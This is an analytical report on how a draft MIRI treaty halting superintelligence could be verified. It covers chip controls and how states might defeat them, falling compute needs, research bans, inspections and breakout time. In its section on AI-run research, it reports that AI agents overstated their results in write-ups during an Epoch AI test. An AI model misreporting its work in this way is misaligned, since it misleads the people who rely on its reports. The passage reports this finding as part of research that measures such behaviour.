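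Petrie and Aarne would use encryption to control which chips can communicate with each other. The owner declares which chips will communicate, and an outside authority approves the list and supplies those chips' public keys. Each chip then encrypts what it sends so that only approved recipients can read it. The private keys stay inside the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the much heavier traffic between neighbouring chips about 3%.

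This method shows which chips are connected and whether any have gone missing, but not what they compute. Pods would also have to be very small to prevent a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since 32 H100s could complete one in a year. A standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips that are newer and faster than H100s, and even 72 H100s would need only 163 days.

Low-communication training further weakens networking limits. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Networking limits are therefore more useful for slowing a violation than for preventing one, and the delay gives inspectors more time to find it.

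The MIRI draft would also allow limits on a chip's speed, memory bandwidth and arithmetic precision. Inspectors could choose settings that suit permitted work but make training difficult.

### Shutting chips off

A chip with an expiring licence shuts off if the licence isn't renewed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an off-switch that would be harder to remove, with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit blocks logic the chip needs to work until the circuit receives a valid authorisation. A circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A faulty circuit could stop a chip that was operating legally, but manufacturers already manage this kind of risk with other components.

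For a treaty, the harder question is who can turn off whose chips. Suppose *n* governments each hold a key, and a chip needs *k* of their signatures to keep working. Then

refusals needed to stop the chip = *n* − *k* + 1.

If a chip needs signatures from three of five governments to run, any three can stop it by refusing to sign. With only two governments, the chip must require either both signatures, which lets each government stop the other's chips, or just one, which lets neither do so.

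Whether chips keep running or stop by default matters as much as the number of signatures required. The MIRI draft's Executive Council takes active decisions by consensus, so if chips ran until the Council decided to disable them, the United States or China could veto a shutdown of its own chips. If chips stopped unless the Council renewed their licences, either government could halt every chip fitted with the control by withholding its consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates joint control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one government fails to respond.

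### A processor that enforces rules

A basic licence permits all work on a chip or none. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want chips to apply more detailed rules that governments can change as the technology changes. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, add two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre and can examine and block the data passing through. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and can erase their private keys or permanently disable the chip if someone tries to open it.

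To enforce a training limit, the guarantee processors have to count the compute that went into a model across thousands of chips. With a single running total, they would count some of it twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and returns it with a total of 3,000. Adding that to chip A's own 2,000 gives 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000.

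Petrie and Aarne solve this by sending a table with a separate entry for every chip. Each guarantee processor keeps the highest figure it has received for each entry and adds up the entries to get the total. For a million chips, the table is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

A developer might still split a prohibited run into parts and present the output of each part as ordinary data for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors either approve large inputs or delay their entry. With a three-month delay, running ten parts in sequence would take more than two years.

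When the count reaches the limit, the guarantee processor can block further training. Governments could instead choose a system that only verifies, in which the processor signs a statement that a model took less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. Governments would decide on any response.

Governments would change the rules through software updates, each signed by an agreed number of governments. They could require more signatures for a new rule than for a small change to a threshold. Updates would be due perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Owners could also lock a rule into their own chips for a fixed period and prove to others that they had done so.

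FlexHEGs can enforce only rules that a program can check, such as a limit on FLOP. Nobody has yet defined a safe model precisely enough for a program to check whether a model is safe. FlexHEGs also govern only the chips that contain them, so a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without them.

### Why a state is a harder opponent than a company

A company that wants to tamper with its chips must rely on a small number of employees, any of whom might report it. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases of this kind of deception. A government can assign hundreds of specialists to the same task, give them advanced laboratory equipment and punish anyone who talks. It may also have helped design or manufacture the chips, and so had a chance to build in a hidden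 weakness. If it leaves the treaty openly, it can put thousands of people to work without hiding them.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best tamper-resistant enclosures available. In early 2025 only four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main US standard for tamper-resistant security devices, though Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of any of them. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out.

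Petrie argues that physical attacks would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is reassuring if a dangerous run needs that many, but a state that altered only a hundred H100s could, in about four months, complete a run large enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit.

### Combining seals with inspections

Tamper resistance has to withstand every attack, while tamper evidence, such as a seal or a camera recording, only has to leave a trace that an inspector finds. A state that wants to remain in the treaty has a strong reason to avoid being caught even once. As with chip records, a few hundred random checks would probably catch a state that altered even 1% of the chips in a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends the standard used in nuclear inspections, which is to detect tampering rather than make it impossible.

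Repairs complicate the use of seals. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Technicians who open a server to fix it could also tamper with it. Inspectors could watch the repairs, or owners could put spare chips inside each enclosure and leave broken ones in place.

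Inspections also have to be frequent, since a thousand altered H100s could finish a prohibited run in twelve days. Seals become useless once a state expels the inspectors, but a control that disables the chip would keep working, at least until the state's engineers defeated it.

### Retrofitting old chips or waiting for new ones

Governments could add controls to existing chips through software, firmware or extra parts, or wait for manufacturers to build them into new ones. Software is the quickest option and the easiest to replace. Firmware is more secure, but normally needs the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne favour a modified network card as the extra part, because traffic between servers already passes through network cards and companies other than the chip's manufacturer can make them. Circuits inside the chip would be the hardest to remove and could access more of its data.

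Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add such circuits to all the leading designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the old ones irrelevant to frontier AI. If manufacturers started in December 2026, both steps would be complete between August 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could be in use within two to four years if they proved easy to install.

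Those dates are too optimistic for a treaty with a fixed limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the share of computing capacity without controls will fall as new chips spread, but 10,000 old H100s will still be able to complete a prohibited run as quickly as they can now. Governments would have to find the old chips and then retrofit them, keep them under human inspection or destroy them, so hardware controls cannot replace the search for hidden facilities.

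### What was ready by late 2026

The MIRI draft relies on estimates that Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in 2024. According to Scher and colleagues, those estimates are that controls able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and less secure versions would take only months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same work but gives 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for widespread deployment. The development figures probably differ because Aarne and his coauthors made separate estimates for different opponents.

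In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still considered two to five years the most relevant estimate. They are more hopeful about installation and think retrofitting could take one or two years if governments are already tracking the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the main controls in April 2026. A rating of "needs research" means that the control is technically plausible, but no working prototype of the full control exists.

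| Control | Rating | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation strong enough for a treaty | Needs research | Commercial attestation on Nvidia's H100 |
| FLOP meter on the chip | Needs research | Performance counters designed for debugging |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Needs research | An Intel product that unlocks paid processor features |
| Networking limits inside chips | Speculative | Limits on cabling outside the chip, rated near-term |
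| Off-switches spread across a chip | Needs research | A detailed circuit design |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Open-source security processors that engineers could adapt |

Some parts are further along than these ratings suggest. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Petrie and colleagues cite another prototype, built with existing security features, for testing a model while keeping both the model and the test private. Neither is a chip that enforces a training limit against its owner's wishes.

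*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. The design targets a dangerous model already running on the chip, whereas most earlier designs target people who should not have it.

Nvidia has made more visible progress on tracking where chips are. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data centre chips to use the tool and prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A manufacturer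 can evidently impose monitoring on foreign customers without waiting for new chips. But proving a chip's location to Nvidia is much easier than proving to a rival government that the chip has not trained a prohibited model.

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results and installing them in a data centre.

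### Security flaws, abuse and foreign buyers

A control added to every AI chip could give them all the same security flaw, which an attacker might use to shut down or sabotage data centres. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and having each side check randomly chosen chips against it. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would decide by majority vote. These precautions would make accidental flaws easier to find, but they acknowledge that a weakness planted by a state could still be very difficult to rule out.

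The people who hold the keys could also abuse them. A government with sole control of licences could cut off a rival's data centres or punish a company that criticised it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this political problem as the main objection to remote shut-off, more than the engineering. Requiring several governments to sign licences would make it harder for one of them to abuse the system, but the group would still have considerable power, which is relevant to whether the regime would become a singleton.

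Petrie and colleagues also suggest a basic set of uses that would remain available without a licence. This would protect ordinary users, but if the basic set contained a security flaw, governments could not fix it without the owners' cooperation. A verification-only system would avoid giving anyone a remote off-switch, but governments would have to stop violations by other means.

Foreign buyers may not want chips that another government can turn off. Petrie replies that controls could increase sales, because governments might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. This argument is persuasive about buyers who cannot get the chips at all, but less so about those who already can.

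A treaty could reduce the commercial disadvantage by requiring the same controls in every manufacturer's chips, including Huawei's. China and the United States would each still have to trust the controls in chips designed by the other's companies. Each would need to take apart samples of every new generation of chips and check them against the published design.

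## Falling compute requirements and restrictions on research

The MIRI draft sets fixed FLOP limits on training, but better methods and data keep lowering the amount needed for any given capability. Even if inspections continued in full and the limits stayed the same, the treaty would grow weaker each year, because ever smaller machines could produce what it forbids.

### How fast the requirement falls

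The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To represent progress, they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with time, as if each parameter and each word counted for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Scher and colleagues round this to a threefold fall each year.

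If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then

years for a hundredfold fall = ln 100 / ln *r*.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, the draft's threshold for prohibition, would then take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep undeclared, can do that in about a week.

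The treaty's Executive Council could respond by lowering the limits. To match a threefold annual fall in compute requirements, it would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to about one after two and a half. Based on MIRI's comparison of an H100 with home computers, a typical consumer PC would exceed the limit after another year or two. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it wrong to try.

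Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall across these lines is sixteenfold per year, and a weighted average is sixtyfold. The paper forecasts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

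Few models lie on each of these lines, so one release can change the result a great deal. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fall continued for a year, the compute required would drop 240-million-fold. Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates, and describes a serious objection to the original threefold figure. The 2024 method assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

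Ho nevertheless now guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold each year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The apparent agreement of several older estimates on three- or fourfold only weakly supports that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two of them are for training a model and a third is for running one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

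A small hidden site may be unable to use some of the measured algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small model to see how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half, and together they increased training efficiency by a factor of less than ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 350-fold. With other improvements included, total progress since 2012 comes to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues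 found. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the 3,400-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Estimates of how much compute the transformer saved also differ. Scher and colleagues put the saving at 7.2-fold and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 60-fold, though both cite the same study by Ho and colleagues. By these estimates, a single invention equaled about two to four years of progress at the threefold rate.

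If better methods yield large gains only in large training runs, a cap on training would slow the search for those methods as well as their use. An invention that works well at scale may look mediocre in a small test, so researchers limited to small tests might discard it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The cap in the MIRI draft would then partly serve the same purpose as its ban on research.

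Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasting the random web pages used to train Llama 2 with the huge amounts of artificial mathematics and code used for the later Qwen3. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han measured the effect by training small models with every combination of one public training recipe and one public dataset per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

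Patel and Han warn that they judged the models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions and left out artificial training data. Filtering may also help small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. That would make inspectors' work harder, because small models are the ones a hidden site could train.

A violator could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Distillation can copy existing capabilities with little compute, but does not by itself produce a model better than the one it learns from. Methods that would let a small training run surpass today's best models are a greater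 threat to a regime meant to prevent superintelligence.

| Source | What it covers | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, a best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
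| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, a forecast | 20-fold | 1.5 years |

### From large data centres to server rooms

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 117,000 H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. A site of that size is hard to hide. The table shows how many years it would take before smaller clusters could achieve the same result in 100 days.

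| H100s needed | Falling 1.57-fold a year | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 10.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 15.7 years | 6.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 16 | 19.7 years | 8.1 years | 3.9 years |

Outsiders become less likely to find a site as it shrinks below about 10,000 H100s, and are unlikely to find one with fewer than 100. If the compute needed for a violation fell threefold a year, it would pass through that range between the third year and the seventh. At the slowest rate, it would not reach 100 H100s until the sixteenth year, which would give governments time to develop better detection, though perhaps not enough for a halt meant to last decades. The table assumes that research continues at its past pace and that chips do not improve. A treaty that slowed either would push the dates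 back.

Other parts of the regime would remain effective for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors monitor each declared chip individually, so smaller violations do not by themselves defeat the monitoring. Monitoring does become more expensive, however, because more people could break the agreement. Controls on chip factories would also weaken eventually, once a simpler factory could make chips good enough for a violation. Even then, a secret factory would be larger than the data centre it supplied, and so easier to find.

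### Training spread over many sites

A violator can also divide a run among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a treaty would encourage this, because companies that train openly prefer a few big data centres, while a state training in secret would avoid them. Its example is sites with 5,000 chips each, but under the draft's limits much smaller sites would be useful. Nine clusters of 16 H100s could together complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days if they lost no time to coordination. If the clusters lost half their capacity, 17 would be enough, and their chips would cost about $8.5 million at 2025 prices.

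In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps and then exchanges its changes with the others. Startups have already trained models with 10 billion parameters across continents this way. By the six-times rule, a model of that size passes the draft's monitoring threshold after about 170 billion tokens of training and its prohibition threshold after about 17 trillion.

An update to every parameter of such a model takes up 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than three minutes, so a site that did this once an hour would spend about 4% of its time waiting. The overall slowdown would probably be greater, because copies of a model that train separately for longer tend to diverge and learn less from each step. Larger models would also have larger updates to send.

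The draft bans such networks. Owners may not link small clusters to get around the 16-chip limit, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Inspectors would still have to find the sites, but Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. The draft therefore also bans research into methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

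### When existing models do the research

The draft would let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this in August 2025 on the grounds that those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If that changed, a data centre's operator could undermine the agreement's purpose without training anything, by using the models to look for better training methods. To inspectors, this could look like ordinary inference.

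By late 2026, models could do a large part of the engineering. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. This task length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

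Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full study of the same name (Owen, 2026). Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique,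 and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but had already learned of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

One invention is a narrow test, and a company can benefit from AI that only speeds up its human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that effect. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central finding is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

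The draft's assumption about existing models is therefore much weaker than it was in August 2025. Models can't yet replace human researchers, but they already seem to speed up researchers' work considerably. If AI doubled the pace of a threefold annual fall, the compute requirement would fall ninefold a year, and a hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. This is only an illustration, since METR measured overall capabilities, not training efficiency. Anthropic also has far more chips and human experts than a hidden group would.

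Weak research judgement might matter less in improving data. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements were the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. It would change the dataset, train a small model, check whether the model improved and try again. Each trial has a measurable result, and models do best on tasks of that kind. The undeclared cluster that the draft allows would be large enough for many such trials.

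A further worry is that each improvement would produce better AI researchers, who would then find the next one sooner. Economists' models of this loop depend on a number *r*, defined so that

doubling total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>.

Progress keeps accelerating if the value is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's review finds that a faster historical rate of progress would raise the estimates, while gains that depend on large training runs would lower them. Ho leans towards thinking that limited compute would prevent an explosion but does not rule one out. A cap on training would tighten that constraint, though better training data might still get around it.

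Inspectors would have to monitor what models do, as well as how people train them, to deal with AI-run research. Scher and colleagues note that companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but say it is unclear how thorough those scans are. They expect monitoring for AI-run research to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advance before a treaty begins. A treaty that took effect now would start with much stronger models than the draft treaty assumed, and governments could not recall models whose weights people had already downloaded.

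### What the draft would ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a limit on training won't last without it, for three reasons. Steady improvement in training methods would gradually bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary computers. A sudden leap, such as the transformer, could do the same with little warning. And an approach unlike today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start. They add that people learn from much less data than current AI does, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

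Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- training methods that spread the work beyond monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a hidden data centre smaller and reduce its power use

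A Research Controls division within the treaty body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

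If training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on a whitelist, data centre inspections would also help enforce the research rules. An unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, even if inspectors never found the laboratory. Treaty staff could also examine the training data for these runs to look for improvements that came from data, under rules to protect private and classified material.

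The whitelist does not apply to runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where researchers would be most likely to test a forbidden idea. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after four years a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would produce a model about as capable as a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP does today.

### Whom inspectors would watch

Each government would have an agency that knew the researchers working near the restricted areas, explained the rules to them and punished violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. To verify compliance, the United States and China would interview each other's researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present if that government wished. They could also track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to tell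 from forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues base the plan on how few people matter most:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

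The second figure starts from the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical reports and allows for companies that publish too little. The figure for the smallest group rests partly on a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model.

If an interviewer could see 200 people a year, interviewing the 5,000 company staff annually would take 25 interviewers, and interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees would take 350. Both numbers are manageable. Interviewing ten million people would take 50,000 interviewers.

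### Objections to a research ban

The draft counts the people who know how to run enormous training projects, but these small groups are the ones that matter only while frontier AI remains expensive. As the compute requirement falls, more people can make useful discoveries with modest equipment. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but concede that a few researchers pursuing a different approach on common hardware would be much harder to detect. They answer that most researchers want legal, paid work, so ending funding and publication would stop most research without having to catch anyone.

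Deciding which research to restrict would also be difficult. A company that cleans its medical records to train a better diagnostic model may develop a filter that improves language models in general. Research into why models misbehave can also show how to make them more capable. If the division forbade all such work, it would stop useful science and perhaps the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow time for. If it permitted the work, data improvements could continue almost unrestricted, and by Patel and Han's measurements, data improvements have saved more compute than changes to the models.

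The ban would also restrict what people may say and teach. American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996. AI methods would be harder to suppress than nuclear weapons information, because thousands of people already know them and textbooks explain the basics.

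Scher and colleagues cite a gentler precedent from 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those biologists shared a concern about what they were making, but AI researchers disagree about the danger, so the draft also relies on penalties. Its notes suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

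Automated research would also undermine the plan by reducing the number of people who know about forbidden work. Interviews, employment records and whistleblower rewards all depend on such people. If ten people direct thousands of AI agents, inspectors have ten possible witnesses instead of a whole laboratory's staff, and the agents have no employment records to check. Scher and Thiergart suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could train AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such training would also do little about a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads it can retrain it not to refuse.

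## What happens when a breach is suspected or found

Suppose a satellite belonging to one Party to the MIRI draft photographs large water-cooled chillers on a small warehouse in another Party's territory. The host has declared no data centre there. The building might store frozen food or hold 10,000 H100s. The draft sets out a procedure for finding out which, and a range of penalties if the suspicion proves right.

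### From a complaint to an inspection

The complaining state notifies the host government, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The host has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the building. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five may be too many.

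If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can take the matter to the Council. The Council can ask technical staff to collect documents, hold closed sessions with experts, or call a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the building within 24 hours. While they wait, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, since someone could be removing a model's weights. Both governments must approve the inspectors.

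Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. The cap prevents harassment but would also limit searches for hidden sites. If only 1% to 4% of alarms were real, as in the earlier illustration, 20 inspections would find less than one hidden data centre on average.

If both sides use all the time allowed, inspectors enter the warehouse six days after the complaint, plus the time the Council takes to decide. Ten thousand H100s could complete five prohibited runs in six days. A state may also request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

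If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. Many violators would probably be companies, not governments. A government that discovers a prohibited run in its own territory must stop it and report it.

### Inspections that either power can block

Because the Council takes active decisions only by consensus, the United States or China can block a challenge inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Each can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, and any resulting penalty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

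Even a better voting rule might not be enough. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when the violator had a great-power patron. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in power or computing data would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would help when governments are afraid to accuse, but the host would still have to let the inspectors in, and frequent false alarms would soon use up the 20 visits.

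The draft instead relies on the United States and China to check on each other. Each would use its intelligence services to run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in person and in writing, every declared training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All Parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or hide prohibited work from them. Every such promise that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found was in a bilateral treaty, although Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral test ban treaty of 1996.

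Independent verification gives a government information but no right to enter a building. If American intelligence suspected a site in China and China vetoed an inspection, the veto would look suspicious, but China might only be protecting a military secret. The United States would have to accept the uncertainty or act alone.

### Protective Actions

As a last resort, the draft allows any Party to take a Protective Action, which can mean sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips, or destroying a data centre in a military strike. A Party may act alone and without the Council's permission, against a member or a non-member, if it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence and its response is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where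 the United States and China also have vetoes.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the evidence doesn't have to show that anyone is close to achieving it. Read literally, this rule means that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, could meet the evidence requirement for an airstrike. Only the requirement of proportionality could then rule out the strike.

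Other clauses are meant to prevent abuse. The attacking state must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop attacking. It may not annex territory or try to change the government, and must end the operation once the threat is gone. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

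The other Parties also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as aggression. The attacked state's restraint matters most, but that state is also the least likely to keep the promise, because it has either already broken the agreement or believes its accuser is wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force implicit, but they make it explicit because they think clear consequences deter violations better.

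### How much time a breakout allows

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break the agreement and its possession of the prohibited system. Other states can prevent the breakout only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

The response has to take effect before training ends and there are weights to copy.

Suppose a government seizes data centres on its own soil that hold a million H100-equivalents, and that a dangerous system takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train. Nobody knows the true figure. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, the run takes

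10<sup>27</sup> / (10<sup>6</sup> × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Other states would detect the breach almost immediately, since the government would have to expel the inspectors. If they spent six days on the dispute procedure, they would have about three weeks left to choose and carry out a response. Sanctions would probably not change the government's mind that quickly. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the run would take only 12 days.

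The same chips would pass the draft's legal limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 42 minutes, too fast for any foreign government to respond. In an open breakout, the limit can therefore only serve as a tripwire. Other states would have time to act only because a dangerous system probably takes far more compute than the limit allows.

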